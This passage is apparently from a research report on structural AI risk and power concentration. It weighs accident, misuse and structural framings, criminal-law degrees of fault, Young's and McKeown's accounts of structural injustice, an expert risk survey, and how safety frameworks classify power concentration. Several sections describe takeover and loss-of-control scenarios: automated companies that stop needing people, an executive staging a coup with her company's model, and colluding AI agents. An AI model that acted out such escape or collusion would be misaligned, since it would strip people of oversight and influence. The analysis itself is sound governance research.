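In his 2020 essay, Dafoe wrote that calling a harm misuse or an accident places responsibility on a person or group who could have prevented it with better motives, more caution or more skill. But he thought it hard to fault any one individual or group for negligence or malign intent over the harms of the combustion engine, such as urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change. Such effects can be diffuse, uncertain and slow to appear, and existing institutions often cope badly with them.

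### What one oil company knew

Climate change fits this description less well than urban sprawl does, because at least one large oil company predicted it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compares the forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. The company's public statements contradicted its own scientists' findings.

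Dafoe's claim still partly holds. If ExxonMobil had stopped selling oil, other producers would probably have supplied most of its customers, so climate change passes the counterfactual test on oil sales. But the company also made a separate choice to mislead the public. Nobody can say how much warming followed from that choice, since other companies also cast doubt on the science and many governments delayed despite good advice. It was still wrong, just as it is wrong for a witness to lie under oath even if the jury would have reached the same verdict.

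The counterfactual test measures how much one actor could have reduced a risk, not whether that actor behaved well. It can also underestimate what the actor could have done if it considers only the actor's own output. An oil company that stopped drilling would have changed little, but one that campaigned for a carbon tax might have cut its competitors' emissions along with its own. AI developers can likewise affect their competitors by lobbying for or against regulation. Anyone applying the test to them should consider what they could change by lobbying as well as by slowing down.

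### Whether "structural" is an excuse

Krueger argues in his 2023 post that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes people who see a danger and accept it. If a developer releases a system recklessly, calling the outcome an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He accepts neither good intentions nor a failure to foresee the particular malfunction as an excuse. Calling the outcome misuse errs in the other direction, because it suggests that someone intended the harm.

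Several readers did not think that "accident" excuses anyone. John Wentworth associated the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, and thought engineers usually meant it that way. Olivier Coutu sided with Krueger, writing that people who work on road safety are giving up the word and that it suggests no one is at fault, as when a child says that breaking a vase was an accident. Steven Byrnes replied that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, where a nuclear reactor partly melted down in 1979, assigned lots of blame. Coutu answered that he would have preferred to call it an incident. Seb Farquhar thought Wentworth's and Krueger's views were compatible. On his reading, Krueger was worried about unintended harm from negligence, which falls between accident and misuse however one defines them.

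Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, thought Krueger had the connotations of "accident" and "structural" backwards, at least for products that a company releases. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounds much more as if the problem lay in the structure and "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

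Krueger called this a good point and granted that there was a rhetorical case against the structural framing, but he thought the framing often described reality better. People who hear only that a developer was careless may conclude that developers should take more care, and overlook the incentives that push all of them to take less care. Both descriptions fit Boeing, which developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a competing Airbus model. That pressure helps explain what Boeing did, but few people think it excuses the company.

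Commenters disagreed about which words to use instead. Evan Murphy suggested "gross negligence" or "recklessness" for catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was meant for somebody else. He also feared that people would argue about developers' psychology instead of examining the AI systems. Dagon thought the line between accident and negligence is always a bit political, because drawing it means assigning blame for things that might have gone differently. For cases where no single actor is negligent, he preferred "inadequate equilibrium", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a bad situation that persists because nobody can improve it alone.

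The thread's participants discussed extinction more than power, as Krueger wanted. When Murphy said that "misuse" still suits cases where people do unsavoury things with obedient AI, Krueger replied that discussion should concentrate on human extinction, because the rest easily becomes too political and makes coordination harder. Bensinger also counted global totalitarianism as a small but real risk if researchers solve alignment. He classed a would-be dictator's loss of control over an AI as an accident, because the dictator's aims made no difference to the result.

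Krueger's priority has a drawback for anyone interested in power concentration, because a company or government can come to dominate while everybody survives, and people will disagree about whether it has wronged anyone. That disagreement makes the question political, but leaving it out of the discussion does not make it less important to the people who lose influence.

### From intent to accident

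A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post proposed borrowing criminal law's long-standing distinctions between degrees of fault. A person may intend a harm, or may aim at something else while knowing that the harm will follow, which lawyers call oblique intent. Someone who knows only that there is a chance of harm is reckless, and someone who should have known of that chance but didn't is negligent. If nobody could have expected the person to know, the harm is an accident.

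These categories are easier to judge when applied to particular decisions. The table applies them to two invented cases, in which a company signs exclusive contracts with data centre owners and a government installs cameras with face recognition.

| Degree of fault | The company's contracts | The government's cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wants to leave its rivals without computers | It wants to identify people who attend protests |
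| Known side effect | It wants computers for itself and knows that its rivals will have none | It wants to catch thieves and knows that people will stop protesting |
| Recklessness | It suspects that rivals may have to close, and signs anyway | Its advisers say a later government might misuse the recordings, and it keeps them anyway |
| Negligence | It never asks how the contracts will affect rivals, as any competent lawyer would have | It never asks who will be able to search the recordings |
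| Accident | A fire destroys the only data centre that its rivals could still use | Years later, an unforeseeable discovery lets people identify masked faces in old recordings |

The contracts and cameras are the same in every row. Only the knowledge and aims of the people responsible differ, so a court would have to rely on emails, minutes and advisers' testimony. The degree of fault can also change over time. If a company's scientists warn it in 1980 about the effects of its product, it can't plead ignorance in 1990, even if the product hasn't changed.

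This scale answers Krueger's complaint fairly well. It covers people who know of a danger and accept it, and it allows that an unintended harm can still be someone's fault. The incentives that affected everybody remain part of the explanation, and may reduce a person's blame without removing it.

The scale also gives companies some incentive to stay ignorant. A company that never studies the effects of its contracts is negligent at worst, whereas one that studies them and goes ahead anyway is reckless. If the law punished only recklessness, cautious lawyers might advise against the study. A duty to assess the effects in advance would remove this incentive, because skipping the assessment would itself be an offence.

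Intent is a poor guide to responsibility when the outcome may not be wrong. A company that tries to win every customer by building the best product intends to dominate, but it has done nothing that most people would condemn. Competition law generally punishes the methods a company uses to gain or keep dominance, such as exclusive contracts, rather than dominance itself. One therefore has to decide whether an act was wrong before its place on the scale matters, and this is harder to decide for a market position than for a death on the road.

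Sometimes no one in particular is at fault. Suppose a tax office, a health service and a police force each build a database for good reasons and follow the privacy rules. Ten years later, a minister merges the three and can look up any citizen's income, illnesses and friends. The minister may have acted wrongly, but the three offices that made this possible did not, and each held only a third of the data.

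### Sorting risks by accountability

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), which classifies the risks that AI poses to whole societies, has a separate category for cases like the three databases. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, sort risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. They took the method from safety engineers, who start from a failure and divide its possible causes at each step so that none is left out. They note that a complete list is not necessarily useful, since one could also sort risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

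Critch and Russell use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where no single institution is primarily responsible for the technology, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the idea. When one institution is primarily responsible, its technology may affect society more than it expected, or in a worse way. The institution may also be indifferent to the harm it causes, which they call willful indifference. Their remaining categories are weaponisation by criminals and by states.

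Their real example of diffusion is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than 1 trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. In one of their fictional examples, employers use a free algorithm to predict which job applicants the police are likely to arrest within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some start to steal. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and news of those arrests reinforces the algorithm's predictions. The employers want reliable staff and the police want to catch thieves, but together they exclude a group of people from ordinary life.

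Critch and Russell use a story about a company that entrenches itself as an example of willful indifference. The company uses software that automatically tests changes to its product and keeps those that attract more users. The software finds that users stay if they create problems for one another that only the company can solve. Some employees object, but it is never a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor finds no proof of wrongdoing because nobody can understand how the software works, and no law requires the company to make it understandable.

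The company in this story never decides to harm anyone, but it deliberately avoids finding out whether it does. Critch and Russell propose making AI systems interpretable and examining companies continually, as regulators do with food and drugs, so that developers have fewer chances to ignore harm. This fits the degrees of fault in the table, because a company with an interpretable system would know about harms that it otherwise only should have known about.

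The distinction between diffusion and indifference is hard to maintain over time. In another of their stories, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, until the automated companies trade mainly among themselves and no longer need people. Nobody is responsible at the start. Later, worried board members can't tell whether their own companies still serve human interests, but the companies keep operating. At that point, the board members resemble the indifferent company more than the traders of 2010. So a risk can begin with nobody responsible, and several parties can become responsible as the evidence accumulates, which is roughly what happened with fossil fuels.

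Critch and Russell have less to offer on a government that extends surveillance. Their category for states is mostly about war, where they hope for AI that helps countries negotiate. To counter criminals, they suggest obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that nobody can remove its safety checks. This could work against an outsider who downloads the program, but it would not stop a chief executive who plans a coup with her own company's model, because she has the unscrambled original.

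For diffuse risks, they propose one or more institutions that can see computing and communications activity worldwide, because individual companies may be unable to notice a harmful pattern among thousands of interacting systems. They leave open whether the public, a government agency, an international organisation or a professional body should have access to this information. The choice matters because an institution that could see everyone's computing would have enormous power.

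### Responsibility without blame

Philosophers were studying harms without obvious culprits well before AI became a concern, usually with sweatshop labour as their example. Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, argued in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) that obligations of justice arise from social processes that connect people, including across borders, and are not limited to people who live under a common constitution.

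Iris Marion Young contrasted two models of responsibility. Under a liability model, people look for whoever directly caused the harm and hold them to account. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it. Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* describes this responsibility as more about preventing future injustice than punishing past injustice. This responsibility does not single out perpetrators, and people can meet it only by acting together.

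The anti-sweatshop movement inspired Young's theory. According to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), the movement recognised that consumers felt responsible for distant garment workers even though they do nothing morally wrong when they buy clothes. Young called this shared responsibility political rather than moral or legal.

Someone who pays for the most popular AI model is in much the same position as someone who buys a cheap shirt. Her subscription helps the leading company spread its training costs over more users, which makes it slightly harder to catch. She has done nothing wrong, and cancelling would make almost no difference. Under Young's model, she still has a reason to join the company's other customers, its engineers and its shareholders in supporting competition rules or a public alternative. This fits the structural perspective, because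 Zwetsloot and Dafoe also think collective action is needed to remove a collective pressure. But each customer can easily ignore a responsibility shared with a billion others.

*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) applies the model to America's wars and raises two objections to it. The first is that the model leads people to play down the guilt of American voters, who as a group chose to continue the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush. The second is that Young did not discover a new type of responsibility, but found a new reason for holding people responsible in the ordinary way. The first objection also applies to surveillance. People who vote for a party that openly promises to identify protesters have done more than take part in an unjust process, and a theory that assigns them only a shared duty to do better seems too lenient.

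### The landlord's elbow room

The political theorist Maeve McKeown has a broader objection, that Young pays too little attention to power. *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* (McKeown, 2024) returns to Young's best-known example, Sandy, a single mother who works in a shopping mall. After her landlord decides to sell the building, Sandy comes close to homelessness through no fault of her own or anyone else's.

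Young wrote that social structures exist only in what people do. McKeown rejects this because the landlord's position exists before the landlord meets Sandy. He owns the property, the state protects his ownership, and his position gives him an interest in making money from the property. Sandy has an interest in changing the housing market, but right now she needs to look like an attractive tenant, and a reputation for campaigning could keep her from getting a good reference.

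In McKeown's account, structures penalize some choices but don't force anyone's decision. A landlord can work with a tenants' association, for example, though he may lose money. Powerful people have more "elbow room", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, because they have more resources to absorb such losses. They are also better able to change the structure, for better or worse. She therefore looks to them first when she asks who is responsible.

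McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. Pure structural injustice results from people acting in acceptable ways, with no ill intent or wish to exploit anyone. Injustice is avoidable when powerful agents could change the unjust structure but don't, and deliberate when they knowingly keep it going. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Young treated homelessness as structural without distinguishing further, whereas McKeown considers it avoidable. She holds that powerful agents who deliberately perpetuate an injustice, or who are able to change it, have a moral responsibility to change it, as well as a shared political one.

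*The Benchmark Trap* applies these distinctions to the tests that researchers use to compare AI models, and classes the injustices it finds there as avoidable. The distinctions also apply to market dominance. If ten similar companies compete and rising training costs slowly drive out the smaller ones, the case is close to pure. If a competition authority could require the largest company to rent computers to its rivals but never does, the concentration is avoidable. It becomes deliberate once the company spends money to keep the authority from acting.

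McKeown's account also implies that responsibility grows with concentration. In the earlier illustration, one developer's withdrawal removed about a thirteenth of the risk of catastrophe when there were ten developers, and almost half when there were two. Each of the two can do far more to change the outcome, so on McKeown's view it has more responsibility than it would as one of ten, even if it reached that position by honest competition. This is a useful correction to the idea that a company has no responsibility if nobody planned its dominance.

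But a powerful agent's freedom to act has limits, as McKeown shows with the example of a teacher who grades students. The teacher has power over them only because parents, universities and employers take the grades seriously. They also limit what the teacher can do, since they will complain if the school hands out meaningless grades. The head of an AI company similarly depends on investors, customers and the owners of data centres, who could all make a costly decision impossible.

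Leaders' dependence on other people's cooperation is worth keeping. If AI systems replaced many of the people whose cooperation a leader needs, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the leader would have more freedom to act and those people would lose influence over the leader. It would then be harder for the leader to claim that circumstances left no choice.

The philosopher Bufacchi agrees with McKeown that an account of structural injustice should include power, but thinks she doesn't define what makes something an injustice or sufficiently analyse the idea of intention on which her deliberate cases depend. Lobbying shows why intention needs more analysis. A company that campaigns against open-weight models may sincerely fear that criminals will use them, while knowing that a ban would also remove its cheapest competitors. On the legal scale of intent, the damage to competition would be a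 known side effect. McKeown's categories need something like that scale to determine whether the company is deliberately perpetuating its dominance.

### Who makes it a race

Developers and governments often justify speed by saying that they are in a race they did not choose. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has challenged this justification. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave warned that merely describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. His *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that the supposed contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence rests more on rhetoric than on evidence about what China is doing.

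His criticism adds to the structural account because a race depends partly on what each side believes about the other, and people with a large audience can change those beliefs. In the earlier example of autonomous weapons, a state did better to hold back as long as it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If officials and company leaders persuade a government to lower its estimate from 60 to 40 percent, it builds the weapons even though the rival has done nothing different. The rival may soon start building in response.

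An official who helped spread the belief in a race can't then cite the race as something outside anyone's control. Nor can a company that asks for subsidies or lighter regulation on the grounds that a foreign competitor is about to win. But an exaggerated race can still become a real one, since a government that expects its rival to build superintelligence has a reason to build it too, regardless of who first spread the idea. Critics who blame people for exaggerating the race also have to be right about the facts. If China were in fact hurrying towards superintelligence, warnings about it would be accurate, and a government that ignored them might leave its citizens exposed. Evidence about what each side is doing therefore matters for assigning blame as well as for strategy.

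### What 272 experts said

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 people who work on AI risk which dangers worried them and who should deal with those dangers (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The panel came from 37 countries and included people from universities, companies, governments and civil society.

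The experts considered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a business-as-usual future and once for a future in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
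|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralization was also a common worry among experts who did not specialise in it. When asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 percent of the panel included it. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent.

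Mitigation cuts the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by nearly three-fifths, but the chance from power centralization by only about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger drops may simply reflect higher starting points, but that can't explain this difference, because power centralization started higher and fell by less. The experts may think that concentrated power is harder to undo. One of them called it perhaps the most persistent risk, since the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The difference is only suggestive, though, because the intervals around the two business-as-usual figures overlap widely and different experts may have rated each risk.

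The panel's 18 percent chance of catastrophe within five years covers very different outcomes. Its scale counts as catastrophe more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a harm such as authoritarian rule that nobody can remove. A dominant company that overcharged a billion customers by $2 a month would pass the financial threshold, since they would lose $24 billion a year, or $120 billion over five years. Some experts might have had that kind of loss in mind, and others a global dictatorship. The risk they rated also combines concentration of power with unfair distribution of benefits, so the figure cannot be used as an estimate of the chance of a coup.

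The percentages, which Saeri and colleagues describe as averages of subjective beliefs, don't come from observed frequencies either. The researchers note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and 79 percent of this panel came from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The 95 percent interval for power centralization, from 12.1 to 24.8 percent, reflects how much the answers varied, not whether the experts were right. The ranking of the risks is probably more trustworthy than the percentages, though the top four are almost tied on severity.

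The panel agreed more clearly about who should act. The experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the panel considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. For power centralization, the experts agreed that users were extremely vulnerable.

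One panellist said the scores were low because affected people lack the leverage to reduce the risk, and that assigning them responsibility could reinforce the harm. Young's model, by contrast, gives affected people such as Sandy a share of the responsibility for changing the housing market, because they take part in it too. The panellist's view is closer to McKeown's, which also ties responsibility to power. The survey couldn't capture Young's distinction between blame and a shared duty to organise, because it defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence and asked for a single rating. An actor with plenty of money and skill but no part in causing a harm could score the same as one that caused it but can't repair it.

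The panel considered infrastructure providers, which supply computing, cloud services or data, the least vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned them comparatively little responsibility for most of those risks. Yet if power concentrates among the owners of data centres while developers overtake one another, these companies may have the most freedom to act. The category also combines suppliers of data with suppliers of computing, and some experts pointed out that their responsibilities differ.

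Saeri and colleagues warn that when responsibility is spread over many actors, none of them may accept it. They call this an accountability sink. They want developers and governments to keep primary responsibility and other actors to provide additional protection. But they expect developers and governments to weaken as safeguards together, because a developer under competitive pressure has reasons to press the government for looser rules.

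The survey's answer is harder to apply to power centralization because the survey counts governments, regulators and standards bodies as one kind of actor. Its categories do not distinguish a minister who orders more surveillance from the regulator who should stop her. When the government is the one gathering power, courts, legislatures, a free press and officials who can refuse an order matter more than a high average score for "governance".

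## Where later frameworks put power concentration, and what they acted on

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for social scientists and historians to join AI policy discussions, and for more work on shared norms and institutions. Many later writers adopted the article's vocabulary, and many list power concentration as a risk, but laboratories and governments have mostly acted on other risks.

### What happened to the word "structural"

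Citations are better evidence of influence than similar wording, since two writers can choose the same word independently. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* and Critch and Russell's taxonomy both cite the 2019 article for one of their categories. So does *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa. It contrasts "proximate" safety, which covers present and fairly tractable problems such as disinformation and biased algorithms, with "structural" safety, which covers longer-term risks that cross borders, including the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few states or corporations.

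Iluobe and Selvan use "structural" differently from the 2019 article, in which the Uber crash had structural causes even though it had already happened. An AI system with the wrong goals fell under the accident perspective in that article, but Iluobe and Selvan count it as a structural risk. They are still as modest about their categories as the original article was, and write that neither is more important than the other.

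Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites both the 2019 article and Kilian for yet another meaning of the term, in which structural risks arise mainly from non-linear causes, such as feedback loops and failures that cascade through a tightly connected system. This is closer to Kilian, who works with complex systems research, than to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whose counterfactual test requires no feedback. No single hiker among the hundred on the slope can do much about the risk, even though the hikers don't influence one another. Chin classifies the environmental harm from data centres as linear, although Clarke and Whittlestone chose climate change as their clear example of structural risk in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*.

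Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* shares an author, Dafoe, with the article and uses a nearly identical counterfactual test. The byline doesn't show who wrote the test, but given the shared author, the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence.

For other documents, the only evidence of a link is the wording. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that AI agents can operate, has the same four headings as the DeepMind paper: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the heading "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" for slow changes in employment, education, inequality and independent judgment. That definition leaves out the competition and incentives that mattered most in 2019, so the shared word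 "structural" is weak evidence of any link.

*What risks does AI pose?*, a reading from the introductory course AI Safety Fundamentals, lists "misuse of concentrated power" among the catastrophic risks that future AI could make worse, along with war and "other coordination failures". In that phrase, the concentration is a condition, and the harm comes when somebody exploits it. The distinction is useful, but a reader could take it to mean that concentrated power is safe if well-intentioned people hold it.

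### Social scientists, historians and research on cooperation

Some social scientists have joined the work on AI risk. Dafoe, a political scientist, contributed to a technical paper at a leading laboratory, and several of the researchers who collect and rank AI risks at MIT also belong to the psychology school at the University of Queensland. Kulveit and colleagues drew on Charles Tilly's history of the state. But there is no evidence that the 2019 article brought any of these people in. Interest in AI grew greatly after 2022, and many of them would probably have come anyway.

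Historians are harder to find. Chin pairs each of six catastrophic risks with a historical precedent, but treats the precedents briefly and mostly takes their causes as settled. The dispute over the railways of 1914 shows how much can depend on the details. Chin's precedent for a sudden loss of control to an AI system is the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the army overthrew an elected government and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Chin acknowledges that people carried out that coup, but the six risks don't include a coup by people who use AI, which the precedent fits better.

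Dafoe's own later research follows up more clearly on the request for norms and institutions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), written with colleagues, examines how AI could help people and machines work together for mutual benefit. It covers what cooperation requires, including the ability to understand others, communicate with them and make credible commitments, and the institutions that support these abilities. Credible commitments would help the two states in the autonomous weapons example, which lacked only trust. The 2019 article had also suggested that a structural perspective could reveal new benefits of AI as well as risks, and this research pursues some of those benefits.

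Cooperation doesn't necessarily reduce the concentration of power. If two companies can more easily make credible promises to each other, they could agree to stop cutting corners on safety, but they could also agree to fix prices and keep a third company out. Two governments could agree to limit weapons while leaving every other country dependent on them. Whether cooperation limits concentration therefore depends partly on who takes part.

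Researchers on multi-agent risk study harms that come from interaction between AI systems, such as collusion or failures that spread between them. This overlaps with the structural perspective, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe were thinking of interaction between people, firms and states. If ten AI agents run by one company begin to collude, the company could switch them off, so the risk fails the counterfactual test for structural risk when applied to that company. If the agents belong to ten companies, the risk may pass.

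### Where each scheme puts power concentration

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and lists. Only 7 percent of these documents, or about five, included multi-agent risks. The average framework covered 8 of the repository's 24 types of risk, and none covered more than 20.

Several prominent frameworks include power concentration, but under different headings. In their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sort risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI, and discuss concentration of power under malicious use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, has sections on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose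 AI, from March 2025, names four systemic risks for developers to assess.

| Scheme | Where power concentration goes | How the authors treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) | Malicious use | As a deliberate harm, next to bioterrorism |
| *International AI Safety Report 2025* | Systemic risks, as market concentration | They review evidence and recommend no particular policy |
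| EU code of practice, third draft (2025) | Outside the four named risks | They name weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Partly misuse, partly structural risks | They develop defences against outside misusers and set structural risks aside |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Systemic risks that accumulate slowly | They describe it separately from races, which they say make every risk worse |
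| Slattery and colleagues | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | They catalogue it without estimating likelihood or severity |

"Systemic" has at least two meanings in this table. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie use it for threats that no single actor intended and that emerge when AI becomes part of social, economic and political systems. The EU code uses it for dangers that come from what a powerful model can do. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with a model's help, the danger would be systemic under the EU code but misuse in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

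Chin reports that the EU draft also lists traits that help to identify a systemic risk, including a link to advanced capabilities, significant impact, high speed, a tendency to compound and harm that is difficult to reverse. Power concentration can compound and be very hard to reverse, but it often develops slowly, and it depends on who owns a model at least as much as on what the model can do. That could explain why it is not among the four named risks, though it doesn't prove that the drafters reasoned this way.

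Slattery and colleagues classify risks by both cause and harm. Their classification of harms has a single heading for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which would cover both a coup and a monopoly. Their classification of causes separates risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intended, and whether they occur before or after people start using the system. A coup and an unplanned monopoly would both have human causes, but only the coup would be intentional, so using both classifications links the two without treating them as the same problem.

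Even so, structure is hard to fit into the classification of causes. Coders had to attribute each risk to humans, to AI or to "other", a label for interactions between the two and for unclear cases. A race or a market fits none of these labels. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified, and that the frameworks they reviewed rarely explained how interactions produce risk. Their list of harms also splits some causes across headings. Malicious surveillance goes under misuse, while the power that surveillance gives a government goes under socioeconomic harm, so an official responsible for only one of these headings would see only part of the problem.

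More than three-quarters of the documents discuss socioeconomic or environmental harm. That domain also includes job losses, copied artwork and the energy use of data centres, so the share that discusses power may be smaller. The number of documents that mention a risk also doesn't measure how serious it is, because authors often borrow from earlier lists and most lists may omit a new danger.

### Scoring risks instead of sorting them

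Chin proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions, which would avoid some of these arguments about headings. They are:

- intent, or whether somebody means to cause the harm;
- competency, or whether the harm comes from what the AI can do or from its failures;
- entity, or whether humans, AI or both cause it;
- polarity, or whether one agent or several are involved;
- linearity, or whether the causes run in a straight line or feed back on one another;
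- reach, or whether the harm falls on outsiders;
- order, or whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

Chin does not score power concentration. The table applies the dimensions to two of this report's invented cases.

| Dimension | A chief executive plans a takeover | A firm dominates because its costs are lower |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional |
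| Competency | The AI's abilities | The AI's abilities |
| Entity | Humans and AI | Humans |
| Polarity | One agent | Several agents |
| Linearity | Mostly linear | Non-linear, since profits pay for a better model |
| Reach | Outsiders | Outsiders |
| Order | Direct | A consequence of earlier growth |

The scores differ on five of the seven dimensions, which supports the view that "power concentration" covers at least two problems. The suggested remedies also differ. For intentional risks, Chin lists measures such as checking customers' identities, strengthening security and detecting malicious use. For non-linear risks, the suggestions include regulating dependencies between organisations and using methods that safety engineers developed for complex systems.

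However, the method does not address the risk from a developer's own leader. Chin's intent dimension covers whether someone has a bad aim, but not whether that person controls the system and its safeguards. An eighth dimension for control would distinguish between a thief who steals a model and an executive who owns it.

More dimensions also make the scheme harder to use. Chin lists three options for entity and two for each of the other six dimensions, which gives 3 × 2^6 = 192 possible profiles. A safety team can use a profile to find remedies, but it would be impractical for a government to set up an office for each one. The scores can also be disputed. Chin describes the harm from biological weapons as confined to those directly involved, although most victims of an artificial epidemic would have had no part in it. Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective and assigns no probabilities.

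### Why Google DeepMind set structural risks aside

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give two reasons for leaving structural risks out of their technical plan. The category is much larger than the others, and each risk in it often needs its own remedy. These risks are also much harder for an AI developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions. The paper also leaves out mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them much less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

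The first reason is convincing, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against both hackers and bioterrorists, but no single technique would deal with a nuclear crisis, a monopoly and a loss of jobs. Saeri and colleagues found a similar obstacle for power centralization in their survey of 272 experts, who attributed the persistence of centralization to economies of scale in computing, advantages that build on themselves, and feedback between commercial and political power. Safeguards inside a model can't address any of these.

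The second reason is persuasive for races, and Shah and colleagues call for broader agreement on standards to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety". It is much less persuasive for the developer's own power. A company might reasonably prefer a law requiring everyone to adopt the audits and shared access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, since some of these measures would cost money or reduce secrecy, but it can adopt them without any competitor's cooperation.

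Shah and colleagues also note that much of their technical work will be relevant to structural risks. If developers can train a model to meet any target, regulators can demand that models follow broad instructions that nobody could write as precise code. A parliament could, for instance, require every model the government uses to refuse to help suspend an election. But this would protect the election only if the parliament could check the training, since whoever controls a model can train it to meet a different target.

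Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 about the difficulty of aligning many AI systems with many people at once. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues also place this problem outside their idea of misalignment, and say that most harms from such failures would be structural risks in their terms. By definition, then, their plan excludes a set of AI systems that each obey their own company and together leave most people with no influence.

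### Do the risks that are easy to test crowd out the rest?

AI laboratories' safety frameworks focus on dangerous capabilities. Chin surveyed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft and found that they generally include tests for particular capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, reported agreement on three kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

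These threats suit a standard procedure, which Shah and colleagues describe for misuse. Researchers work out how somebody could cause severe harm and which abilities the model would need. They design tasks that require those abilities, set a score at which misuse becomes possible, and forecast when models will reach it. If a model reaches that score, the company adds safeguards, and a separate team tries to get around them.

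Power concentration can't be tested this way, because it isn't a property of a model. The same system would have very different political effects if ten companies had it than if one general did. But concentration can still be measured. Competition authorities often add up the squares of companies' percentage shares of a market, so ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000 and two equal companies score 2 × 50² = 5,000. A regulator could also count how many people can change a model's training without anyone else's approval, or how many suppliers a police force could switch to. Nobody has shown which of these figures best predicts an abuse of power, so any threshold would be harder to justify than one for hacking skill.

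There is some evidence that risks that are easy to test for shape the wider discussion. Chin chose three of the six risks in the paper because laboratories already test for the abilities behind them. Three of the four risks named in the EU's draft code (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) closely match the Frontier Model Forum's list. Severity alone doesn't explain the selection, since the 272 experts gave power centralization almost the same average severity rating as weapons and cyberattacks.

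But "crowding out" means that attention to one risk reduces attention to another, and this evidence doesn't show that. Some laboratory staff who test hacking skills would otherwise be doing ordinary engineering, not studying the separation of powers. The lists may also overlap because developers know their own models best and should start there. Exclusive access is the more certain problem. If a company responds to a test by restricting a capability to a small group, that counts as a success under a framework that measures only the capability.

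### What companies admit and governments have agreed

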